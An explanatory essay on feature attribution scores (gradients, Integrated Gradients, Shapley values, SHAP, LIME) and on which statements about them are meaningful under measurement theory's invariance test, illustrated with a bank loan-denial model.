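# When a feature attribution score supports a meaningful statement about a model

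## Attribution scores and the statements people draw from them

A feature attribution score is a number that expresses how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees return predictions without reasons, so lenders, doctors, developers and others who have to check or defend those predictions use attribution methods to score each feature. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and two methods often give different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

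Most readers turn attribution scores into statements about what the model did. In measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, a statement about numbers is meaningful if its truth does not depend on arbitrary choices such as the unit. We can apply the same test to statements about attribution scores.

### A declined loan

Suppose a bank's model declines an applicant, and the loan officer sees scores of −1.2 for debt, −0.8 for income and −0.5 for length of credit history. The model starts at −1, adds 0.04 for every thousand dollars of income, subtracts 0.06 for every thousand dollars of debt, and adds 0.10 for every year of credit history. The applicant earns 40 thousand dollars, owes 30 thousand and has two years of history, so the model's output is −1.0. The bank compares this with a typical successful applicant, who earns 60 thousand, owes 10 thousand and has seven years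 of history, for an output of 1.5. Each score is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants on that feature. For debt, that is −0.06 × 20, or −1.2.

The officer might now say any of five things: debt counted against the applicant; debt counted for more than income; debt counted one and a half times as much as income; debt accounts for 48% of the gap between this applicant and the typical one; or debt is the only feature with a score below −1, so only debt goes in the letter.

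Somebody at the bank chose the typical applicant, and somebody also chose the scale for the model's output and the rule for dividing the gap among the three features. These choices aren't part of the model, so some of the five sentences might not stay true if the choices had been different, even though all five sound like descriptions of the model.

American lenders have to put statements of this kind in writing when they deny credit. The official commentary of the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires creditors to disclose the principal reasons for a denial. These reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so "length of residence" is enough. A lender who chooses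 these reasons from attribution scores relies on the scores' signs, their order and a cut-off, but makes no claim about their size.

### Model, baseline, value function, completeness

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number. Each $x_i$ is a feature. If a classifier has many classes, an attribution method explains one class at a time.

That one number can be expressed on several scales. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits equals the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The bank's model outputs the log-odds of approval. Its output of −1.0 for the applicant corresponds to a probability of about 27%, and its output of 1.5 for the typical applicant corresponds to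 about 82%. The gap between them is 2.5 in log-odds, or about 55 percentage points in probability.

The baseline $x'$ is the reference input, here the typical applicant. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a baseline. They argue that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image classifier, they suggest an entirely black image as the baseline. Choosing a different baseline can change the scores.

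A method that switches features on and off also needs a value function, a rule $v(S)$ that defines the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as present. The simplest rule gives the features in $S$ their actual values and leaves the others at the baseline. If only the applicant's debt is treated as present, the bank's model receives the actual debt of 30 thousand, the baseline income of 60 thousand and the baseline history of seven years, and returns 0.3.

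Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$. In the loan report, −1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.5, which is −1.0 minus 1.5. The literature also knows the property, with small differences in set-up, as efficiency, summation to delta and local accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as especially desirable where somebody uses the output as a quantity, as an insurer does with a premium. But it fixes only the total. Any amount can move from one feature to another without disturbing the sum.

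### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output in one feature at the input:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A feature's gradient describes what a very small change in the feature would do, which differs from what the feature has contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would add more to the total if it went into the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the total and the second only 10,000.

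Those contributions are an instance of gradient times input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the feature were zero. The method therefore has an implicit baseline of zero. It gives the loan applicant's income a score of +1.6 because it compares an income of 40 thousand with no income.

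Both scores use the slope at a single point, and the slope there can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although the output has risen by 1 since $x = 0$. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

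$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, the average slope is one half over a distance of 2, so the score is 1, the correct value. To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at the point $\alpha$ of the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope in $x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that $f(x) - f(x')$ equals the sum of the scores.

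The baseline Shapley value needs no slopes, so it also works for decision trees. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost among the players who caused it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it with the plain value function described above:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

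$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The features can be switched one by one from baseline to actual value in any order. The score of feature $i$ is the change in the output when feature $i$ switches, averaged over all possible orders. Every order starts at $f(x')$ and ends at $f(x)$, so the changes within it add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and so do the scores.

SHAP and LIME are also widely used. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes Shapley values with a different value function, where $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the actual values of the features in $S$. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), switches off parts of the input at random and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to the altered inputs closest to the original. It reports the linear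 model's coefficients as scores. These coefficients need not satisfy completeness because, as Lundberg and Lee point out, LIME's weights are chosen heuristically.

The names SHAP and LIME don't specify the output scale. According to the SHAP documentation, the software's explainer for tree models works by default in log-odds for an XGBoost boosted-tree classifier and in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest, though the two reports can look alike. Ribeiro and colleagues fit LIME to the probability of a class, but a user can fit it to the log-odds instead. The coefficients then describe changes in the log-odds rather than the probability, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

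### A case worked by hand

For the bank's model, Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value give identical scores, because the model is linear and a change in debt has the same effect whatever the income. The two methods can give different scores even for a simple nonlinear function. Sundararajan and Najmi use $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 216 at the input (5, 1).

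The slope with respect to each feature is $3(x_1 + x_2)^2$, which is 108 at the input. Gradient times input is therefore 540 for the first feature and 108 for the second. These scores add up to 648, which is three times the change they ought to explain.

For Integrated Gradients, a point on the line is $(5\alpha, \alpha)$, where the slope is $3(6\alpha)^2 = 108\alpha^2$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 36. Multiplying by each feature's change along the line gives 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36.

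The baseline Shapley value is calculated from the output at four combinations of the features: 0 with neither present, 125 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 216 with both. Adding the first feature raises the output by 125, and then adding the second raises it by 91. In the reverse order, the second feature raises it by 1 and the first by 215. Averaging over the two orders gives 170 for the first feature and 46 for the second.

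| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 108 | 108 | 216 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 540 | 108 | 648 | 5.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 180 | 36 | 216 | 5.0 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 170 | 46 | 216 | 3.7 |

(That the two gradients also sum to 216 is a coincidence of this input.)

The first feature's scores of 180 and 170 differ because the two methods divide the interaction between the features differently. The first feature alone produces 125 and the second alone produces 1. The remaining 90 appears only when both are present, and no fact about the function assigns it to either. The baseline Shapley value gives each feature 45, while Integrated Gradients gives 55 to the first and 35 to the second. The expanded cube contains the terms $3x_1^2x_2 = 75$ and $3x_1x_2^2 = 15$, and Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to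 the exponents, so the first feature gets two thirds of 75 and one third of 15.

Theorems can single out one split, but each starts from its own list of requirements. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the baseline Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy mostly the same requirements and differ in one. The baseline Shapley value guarantees that raising a feature does not lower its score if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Integrated Gradients guarantees that the scores are proportional to the feature values if the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, which is why it gives the exact 5 to 1 split above. Sundararajan and Najmi find the Integrated Gradients result "a bit more principled" in this case, but they do not prove this judgement. The original paper on Integrated Gradients overstated the method's uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations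 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work produced counterexamples, and offers four characterizations that each single out the method only within a given class of attribution methods.

### Five forms of statement, three directions of comparison

The officer's five sentences are examples of five forms, which between them cover most of what people say about attribution scores.

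| Form | In symbols | About the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $\phi_i < 0$ | Debt counted against the applicant |
| Ranking | $\lvert\phi_i\rvert > \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ | Debt counted for more than income |
| Ratio | $\phi_i / \phi_j = 1.5$ | Debt counted one and a half times as much as income |
| Share | $\phi_i / (f(x) - f(x')) = 0.48$ | Debt accounts for 48% of the gap |
| Threshold | $\phi_i < -1$ | Debt is bad enough to go in the letter |

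Some of these statements need care even before anyone asks whether they are meaningful. A ranking can order features by absolute value, as in the table, or by signed value, which puts debt last of the three. A share is easy to interpret only if all the scores have the same sign. If income had scored +0.5, debt −3.0 and credit history 0, debt would account for 120% of the gap. A threshold depends on a number that somebody had to choose, in this case −1.

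Interviews provide some evidence of which forms practitioners use. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies when two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one cited differences in the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, which is a ranking with a cut-off. Nineteen cited the sign, eighteen the order among the top features, and sixteen the order of particular pairs, such as salary and credit score in a loan approval. The sample is small, and people may take in more than they said they look at. Ratios and shares are not among these criteria, though anyone who looks at a bar chart of scores sees ratios in the lengths of the bars.

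All but one of the 25 also held that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. Their reason was that LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP reports values that sum to the probability of the predicted class. The conclusion is sensible, but their description of SHAP is only sometimes right. SHAP values sum to the prediction only when the model's expected output is added, and for many tree models that prediction is in log-odds by default.

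Even with the method fixed, scores can be compared in three ways. The officer who compares debt with income is comparing two features within one prediction. Both scores refer to the same output, but the features may have different units, such as dollars and years. A customer who asks why debt scored −1.2 for her and only −0.6 for her neighbour is comparing two inputs to one model, and one applicant may be much further from the typical applicant than the other. The bank's risk department compares models. If the score for the same applicant's debt goes from −1.2 to −0.9 after retraining, the department may want to report that the new model relies on debt a quarter less. That claim assumes that a point of output means the same thing in both models.

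## What measurement theory means by a meaningful statement

When people measure things, they assign numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. A carpenter without a ruler can still lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or join them end to end to make a longer rod. A scale of length gives the longer rod the larger number, and gives the joined rod the sum of the two numbers. If $a \succ b$ means that rod $a$ is longer than rod $b$, and $a \circ b$ is the rod made by joining them, the scale $m$ must satisfy

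$$a \succ b \iff m(a) > m(b), \qquad m(a \circ b) = m(a) + m(b)$$

Measurement theorists prove two kinds of theorem about such maps. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) explains both to researchers in information retrieval (IR), the study of search engines. A representation theorem shows that such a map exists if the rods meet certain conditions. A uniqueness theorem identifies all the other maps that would work equally well. For length, these are the positive multiples of the first map, as when converting metres to feet. Squaring the numbers would preserve the order of the rods' lengths but not their sums. Rods of length 2 and 3 make a rod of length 5, but their squares, 4 and 9, add up to 13, not 25.

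An admissible transformation replaces one map with another that is equally good. It changes the numbers but not what they represent. Some attributes have scales even though they have no operation like joining end to end. Additive conjoint measurement, for example, constructs scales from how two factors trade off against each other.

### Five types of scale

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus "is not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until somebody says what it means to add sensations. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) replied that the committee really disagreed about the word "measurement". He proposed to count any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement, and to classify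 scales by their admissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to the numbers without spoiling their use.

Stevens distinguished nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he later called ratio scales with a natural unit, such as counts, "absolute".

| Scale type | Example | Admissible transformations | True | False | Meaningless |
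|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Dialling codes used as labels for countries | Any one-to-one replacement | Codes 61 and 39 stand for different countries | Codes 61 and 39 stand for the same country | Country 61 is greater than country 39 |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Any increasing function | Diamond (10) is harder than quartz (7) | Talc (1) is harder than quartz | Diamond is ten times as hard as talc |
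| Interval | Temperature in °C | $m' = \alpha m + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ | The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C | The rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 20°C to 30°C | 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C |
| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | $m' = \alpha m$, with $\alpha > 0$ | A 20 kg sack is twice as heavy as a 10 kg sack | A 20 kg sack is three times as heavy as a 10 kg sack | A 20 kg sack is ten heavier than a 10 kg sack |
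| Absolute | Number of children | None except leaving the numbers alone | A family of three children has one more than a family of two | A family of three children has twice as many as a family of two | None |

In Fahrenheit, 20°C and 10°C become 68°F and 50°F, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.36. Nothing about the weather has changed. The zero of each scale is a convention, and a ratio of two readings depends on where the zero is. Ratios of differences are safe on an interval scale, because the constant $\beta$ cancels in each subtraction and the factor $\alpha$ cancels in the division:

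$$\frac{(\alpha m(a) + \beta) - (\alpha m(b) + \beta)}{(\alpha m(c) + \beta) - (\alpha m(d) + \beta)} = \frac{m(a) - m(b)}{m(c) - m(d)}$$

Temperature also has an absolute zero, and the Kelvin scale starts there, which makes it a ratio scale. In kelvins the two readings are about 293 and 283, so the claim that one is "twice as hot" as the other is meaningful but false. The same claim is meaningless if we have only the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

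The scale types form a hierarchy. Every transformation admissible for a ratio scale is also admissible for an interval scale, and every one admissible for an interval scale is also admissible for an ordinal scale. As the set of admissible transformations shrinks, more statements become meaningful.

Statements about averages can fail the test, as statements about single readings can. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) compares five temperatures in Paris (2, 2, 4, 8 and 36°C) with five in Rome (1, 2, 4, 15 and 34°C). Paris has the lower arithmetic mean in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit. But which city has the higher geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five readings, depends on the temperature scale. It is Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) and Rome in Fahrenheit (48.17 against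 46.74).

### Invariance as the criterion

Stevens applied this idea to statistics such as means and medians. Suppes extended it to statements in general. A statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful, according to Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, only if its truth value stays the same under the appropriate transformations. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, then made meaningfulness a standard problem of the theory, next to representation and uniqueness. Later writers usually turn the condition into a definition. If $P(m)$ is a statement about the numbers that scale $m$ assigns, it is meaningful when

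$$P(m) \text{ is true} \iff P(f \circ m) \text{ is true, for every admissible transformation } f$$

Here $f \circ m$ is the scale that results from applying $f$ to every number $m$ assigns. If a statement involves several scales, its truth value must stay the same even when each scale changes independently. Galileo's law that the distance a body falls is proportional to the square of the time meets this requirement. Switching from metres to feet and from seconds to minutes changes the constant of proportionality, but the law remains true. The claim that a sack's weight exceeds a rod's length does not meet it, because switching from kilograms to grams can turn the claim from false to true.

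Louis Narens and R. Duncan Luce generalized Stevens's list in the 1980s. They classified scales by how freely their admissible transformations can move points and by how many points must be fixed before no others can move. A ratio scale needs one fixed point, because once we know which weight counts as 1, every other weight has its number. An interval scale needs two, such as the freezing and boiling points of water.

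Geometers had long used the same idea. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed characterizing each kind of geometry by a set of transformations and the properties they leave unchanged. We can shift, turn or enlarge a triangle without changing its angles, so "this triangle has a right angle" is a statement of ordinary geometry. "This triangle points upwards" is not, because turning the triangle can make it false. Falmagne and Narens (1983) describe meaningfulness in measurement as very close to Klein's notion of invariance. They also connect it with dimensional analysis, which physicists use to check that the units in an equation match.

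The invariance test is more reliable when it rejects a statement than when it accepts one. If a statement becomes false when the unit changes, it can't be reporting a fact about the measured things alone. It is harder to show that every invariant statement does report such a fact. Probability has an absolute scale, so "the third decimal of the probability of rain is a 7" passes the test automatically, but it hardly describes a relation among events. Suppes's "only if" commits him only to the view that invariance is necessary. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) adopts the full definition, which makes invariance both necessary and sufficient, but claims wide agreement only that invariance is desirable and that meaningfulness implies it. It also reports that some theorists find the general definition imprecise.

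### Meaningful, true, useful and legitimate

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if whether it is true doesn't depend on the choice of unit, so a meaningful statement can be false. Roberts and colleagues give the example "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago", which is meaningful because it is false in kilograms, in pounds and in every other unit.

A meaningful statement is also not necessarily useful. Usefulness depends on who needs the information and for what, so the same statement can help with one decision and not another. Even a false statement can be useful. For example, someone who reads that a patient's weight has grown a thousandfold learns that the records probably contain a mistake.

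Roberts and colleagues add legitimacy, meaning that people collect and use the information within cultural, historical, organizational and legal limits. If the law forbids a lender to consider an applicant's religion, a statement about how much religion counted in a loan decision might be meaningful, true and useful to an auditor, but the lender's use of religion would still be illegitimate. They hold that numerical information needs all three properties to be relevant to a decision. Only meaningfulness has a precise definition, and they acknowledge that the other two are hard to formalize.

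### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Stevens also concluded that the scale type of the data limits which statistics one may compute. Means, for example, require at least an interval scale. Many statisticians rejected this conclusion, and Stevens himself softened it. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, but that averaging them often leads to fruitful results and banning the practice would probably serve no good purpose.

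*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) retells a story that Frederic Lord used in 1953 to attack the rule. A professor sells numbers for football jerseys, and the first-year students accuse him of selling them unusually low ones. He protests that the numbers are only labels. The statistician he consults adds them up, averages them and tests the accusation anyway, remarking that the calculations work the same way wherever the numbers came from.

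The calculation answers the students' complaint. Ferrante and colleagues cite a later analysis by Scholten and Borsboom, who argue that the means tell us about the machine that handed out the numbers, and whether somebody had tampered with it, rather than about the players. Scholten and Borsboom show that the machine's bias can be measured on an interval scale. "The first-year students got lower numbers on average" is then a meaningful statement about the machine, although "this player is twice that player" is still meaningless.

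Velleman and Wilkinson describe a raffle in which guests received consecutively numbered tickets, starting with 1, as they came in. The winning number was 126. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people, which treats it as a count. A man with ticket 56 concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. Velleman and Wilkinson infer that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows, and so is not a fixed attribute of the data.

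This is a strong objection to textbooks and software that assign a scale type to each column of data and then forbid calculations. It hardly weakens the invariance test, which applies to statements. Each guest made a statement about a different attribute, and each statement has its own admissible transformations. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend that an analyst who has reached a conclusion ask whether the data can reasonably have the scale type it requires.

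Another of their objections, taken from the statistician John Tukey, is harder to answer. Real instruments have calibration errors, so a thermometer that reads slightly too high at the top of its range doesn't give an exact interval scale. If we must then call its readings ordinal, we lose most of the information in them. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, similarly argues that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. Rizza (2025) objects that such philosophical assessments, including Larroulet Philippi's, have detached measurement theory from the scientific work that motivates it. Whoever is right, statements based on the readings of Tukey's thermometer need a margin of error, and the
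 calibration error doesn't make "twice as hot" a meaningful statement.

### The dispute over scoring search engines

The argument about averages came up again in information retrieval, where researchers score an engine's results for each query and then compare the engines' average scores. One popular score, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant document is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and so on. In 2017 Norbert Fuhr told his colleagues to stop using it. Moving the first relevant document from first to second place lowers the score by 1/2, the same drop as moving it from second place to infinitely far down the list. Fuhr concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, which would make its averages meaningless.

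Suppose engine A puts the first relevant document in first place for one query and in fifth place for another, while engine B puts it in second place both times. A has the higher average reciprocal rank, 0.6 against 0.5. If the scores are instead equally spaced points, from 5 for first place down to 1 for fifth, B has the higher average, 4 against 3. Both scorings put the possible outcomes for a single query in the same order.

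Ferrante and colleagues proposed a replacement of this kind in 2021. They sort every possible page of results by the existing score and use each page's position in that order as its new score. When they tried this on seven common measures with standard test collections, it changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differ significantly. The choice of scoring therefore matters in practice, but the experiment can't establish which scoring is right.

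Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, rejects the whole programme. He points out that professors' ranks are ordinal, but a university with a published pay scale of 700, 750, 850 and 1000 dollars a week can still calculate that ten professors earn 825 dollars on average. The pay scale converts ranks into money, and nobody asks whether the average would hold under a different pay scale. Moffat says the same of a conference that scores its referees' verdicts from −3 for "strong reject" to +3 for "strong accept". A different scoring might admit different papers, but the average is defensible if the organizers fixed the scoring before seeing the outcomes and can justify it. Similarly, if a search company found that its users value a relevant document at 1 cent in first place, half a cent in second and a third of a cent in third, reciprocal rank would measure usefulness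 to those users.

Ferrante and colleagues reply that a good reason for choosing the numbers doesn't create an interval scale. They maintain that an interval scale needs equally spaced steps, so even the salaries don't qualify. They also object that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense, in which a measure can be more or less meaningful, whereas a statement is either invariant or not.

They are right about the word, but their case for equal spacing is weaker. They quote Stevens as if he had said that intervals on an ordinal scale are unequal. He wrote that means computed on such a scale are "in error to the extent that" the intervals are unequal, which leaves open whether they are. A unit has to mean the same thing all along the scale, but the observed values can lie anywhere on it, and the temperatures in their own comparison of Paris and Rome are not equally spaced.

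Equal spacing does solve a real problem, though. Suppose we know only that the step from result page 2 to page 3 is bigger than the step from page 1 to page 2. The scores 0, 1 and 3 fit this, and so do 0, 1 and 2.5, but changing the unit and zero can't turn one set into the other. If the steps are equal, only 0, 1, 2 and its rescalings fit. Outside information can also settle the relative sizes of the steps, as dollars do for the salaries. Moffat's company with its survey is imaginary, so the dispute is about whether anyone actually has such information about the usefulness of search results.

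His defence of mappings fixed in advance holds for a statement that includes the mapping. "The professors earn 825 dollars on average under this year's pay scale" doesn't have to be true under another pay scale, because it is only about this year's. "Paper X is better than paper Y" is a wider claim, and choosing the scoring in advance doesn't support it. Choosing early keeps the organizers from picking whichever scoring favours the papers they like, but the ranking still depends on the scoring they picked.

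### From a claim about numbers to a claim about things

Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, takes a middle position in this long dispute. In his example, the head of a company asks 50 employees to rate its sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. The men's ratings average 3.2 and the women's 2.1, a statistically significant difference. The test requires no measurement theory, because it concerns only the distribution of answers on this questionnaire. But the head of the company presumably wants to know whether men and women differ in their attitudes, or whether dissatisfied women are more likely to leave. Mayo-Wilson calls these research hypotheses, and she needs further assumptions to draw conclusions about them from the ratings.

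He uses a problem that the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus raised in 1978 to show how the step can fail. Two groups memorize letters and try to recall them at two later times. The probability of correct recall drops by about 0.25 in group A and 0.08 in group B, so group A seems to forget faster. But if the curve relating recall to memory strength is steep in one range and flat in another, the underlying strength may have dropped by only 0.2 in group A and by 0.3 in group B. In that case, group B forgot faster, even though the recall data are correct.

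Mayo-Wilson then states when the step is valid. He distinguishes scale-specific claims, such as "Ada's height in inches is twice that of Boris", from scale-free ones, such as "Ada is twice as tall as Boris". The second follows from the first if the scale-free claim is meaningful and inches are an admissible scale for height, because a meaningful claim that is true on one admissible scale is true on all of them. In the memory experiment, the conclusion about forgetting would follow if memory strength had an interval scale and recall were a linear function of it.

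These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Mayo-Wilson stresses. Suppose two running teams race and somebody records only the order of finish. Finishing places are not an admissible scale for time, since the gaps between runners are unknown. But the order can still show which team had the faster average time if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other.

The loan officer reads scores of −1.2 for debt and −0.8 for income and says that debt counted one and a half times as much as income. This likewise turns a claim about scores on a particular scale into one that doesn't refer to a scale. The officer could look up which other scales are admissible for length or weight, but for attribution scores someone first has to decide which changes in how a model is written down leave it the same model.

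## Which redescriptions of a model should leave a statement unchanged

The bank could store income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, provided that it also cut the weight from 0.04 to 0.00004. Every applicant would get the same output as before. A redescription is a change like this one, which affects how people write a model down but not how it behaves on any valid input. The reason for holding attribution statements to the invariance test fits into two premises and a conclusion:

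1. If a statement is about a model's behaviour, its truth value does not change when only the description of the model changes.
2. The units, zero points and codings of the features belong to the description, and so does a constant added to the logits of all the classes.
3. So a statement whose truth depends on any of these is not about the model's behaviour alone.

The conclusion rules out some common readings of gradients, such as "credit history matters more than debt" in the bank's model. The slope for credit history (0.10 per year) is larger than the slope for debt (0.06 per thousand dollars). But if the bank recorded credit history in months, its slope would be about 0.008, smaller than the slope for debt. The ranking therefore depends partly on the bank's choice of units.

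### What counts as behaviour

If a statement is true under one description of a model and false under another, and the model behaves the same way under both, then almost by definition the statement depends on something other than the model's behaviour. The statement "the slope is 0.10 per year of credit history" stays true after the bank switches to months, because it names its unit.

It is harder to say which inputs the behaviour covers. Suppose the bank's form asks for mortgage debt, other debt and total debt, so that the first two always add up to the third. The model could subtract 0.06 for every thousand dollars of total debt, or it could ignore the total and subtract 0.06 for every thousand dollars of each part. Every real applicant would get the same result from both versions, but total debt scores −1.2 in the first and 0 in the second. If behaviour means the outputs for valid inputs,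 these are two descriptions of one model, and only the combined score for debt, −1.2 either way, is a fact about it. If behaviour also includes the outputs for impossible applicants, such as one whose mortgage exceeds her total debt, these are two different models, and we can accept both sets of scores.

Attribution researchers often require only the weaker kind of invariance. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the standard axioms, meaning that functionally equivalent models receive identical attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this when two models give the same output on every conceivable input, because their slopes are then the same too. Its attributions can differ when the outputs match only on valid inputs, as with the three debt fields. A statement about a bank's lending concerns people who can apply, so it seems appropriate to use the stricter requirement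 that attributions match whenever the models match on valid inputs.

A statement about a model should not change when a feature's units change. Sundararajan and Najmi make this a requirement on attribution methods, which they call affine scale invariance. For example, a temperature feature must get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The statement also should not depend on how categories are coded, since a bank can record renters as 1 and homeowners as 0 or the other way round. The same applies to adding 5 to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

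Owing nothing is a real condition, but the number that represents it is a convention. If the bank recorded debt as thousands of dollars above 10 thousand, a debt-free applicant would have the number −10 and would still be debt-free. This change leaves a comparison with a debt-free applicant intact, but it alters a comparison with whichever applicant has the number 0, because 0 now means a debt of 10 thousand dollars.

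### Scores without a prior ordering

A measurement theorist might object that attribution scores have no scale type at all. We can see which of two rods is longer before we assign them numbers, but nobody has observed that debt contributed more than income before computing the scores. The method computes them from a formula, and "contributed more" just means having the larger score. Without an independently observed ordering, there is nothing for a representation theorem to represent, and so no uniqueness theorem to establish which transformations are admissible. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, report that the representational school made a similar complaint against Stevens's broad definition of measurement, insisting that a rule for assigning numbers needs firm empirical grounds.

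The objection is right about scale types in general, but the argument from redescription doesn't depend on them. Physicists can calculate density from mass and volume without first ordering things by density, which Luce and Suppes call derived measurement. Changing from kilograms to grams alters every density in a known way, so we can work out which statements about density it leaves unchanged. We can likewise calculate what a redescription does to each attribution score. However, somebody has to draw up and defend the list of redescriptions, whereas for length the list follows from a theorem.

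### Contributions recovered from a ranking

The full theorem does apply to attribution in one case. Additive conjoint measurement applies when an attribute depends on two or more factors, as the loudness of a tone depends on its intensity and frequency. It constructs a scale for each factor using only how combinations of the factors rank on the attribute. The economist Gérard Debreu published the first version in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an independent algebraic version in 1964.

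For a model, the combinations are inputs and the order is the order of their outputs, which anyone who can run the model can observe. Write $(a, x) \succsim (b, y)$ if the model's output for the input $(a, x)$ is at least as high as for $(b, y)$. An additive representation consists of two functions $u$ and $w$ such that

$$(a, x) \succsim (b, y) \iff u(a) + w(x) \ge u(b) + w(y)$$

If the order meets the conditions described below, such functions exist, and any other pair that works has the form

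$$u' = r\,u + s, \qquad w' = r\,w + t, \qquad r > 0$$

Each feature has its own arbitrary shift, $s$ or $t$, but both share the unit $r$. Now take a baseline $(a', x')$ and measure each feature's contribution from there. The shifts and the unit cancel, as they do for temperature differences, so the ratio

$$\frac{u(a) - u(a')}{w(x) - w(x')}$$

is the same for every admissible pair of functions. Relative to a stated baseline, "debt counted one and a half times as much as income" is then meaningful in the strict sense.

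We can check this for the bank using only its ranking of applicants. Someone who owes 20 thousand dollars more needs 30 thousand dollars more income to keep the same rank. Each extra 10 thousand dollars of income makes up for about 6.7 thousand dollars of debt, whether income rises from 30 to 40 thousand or from 50 to 60 thousand. So these steps in income are equal, like the centimetre marks on a ruler, Luce and Suppes's example of a standard sequence. The applicant's extra debt is worth three steps and her missing income two, so the ratio is 1.5.

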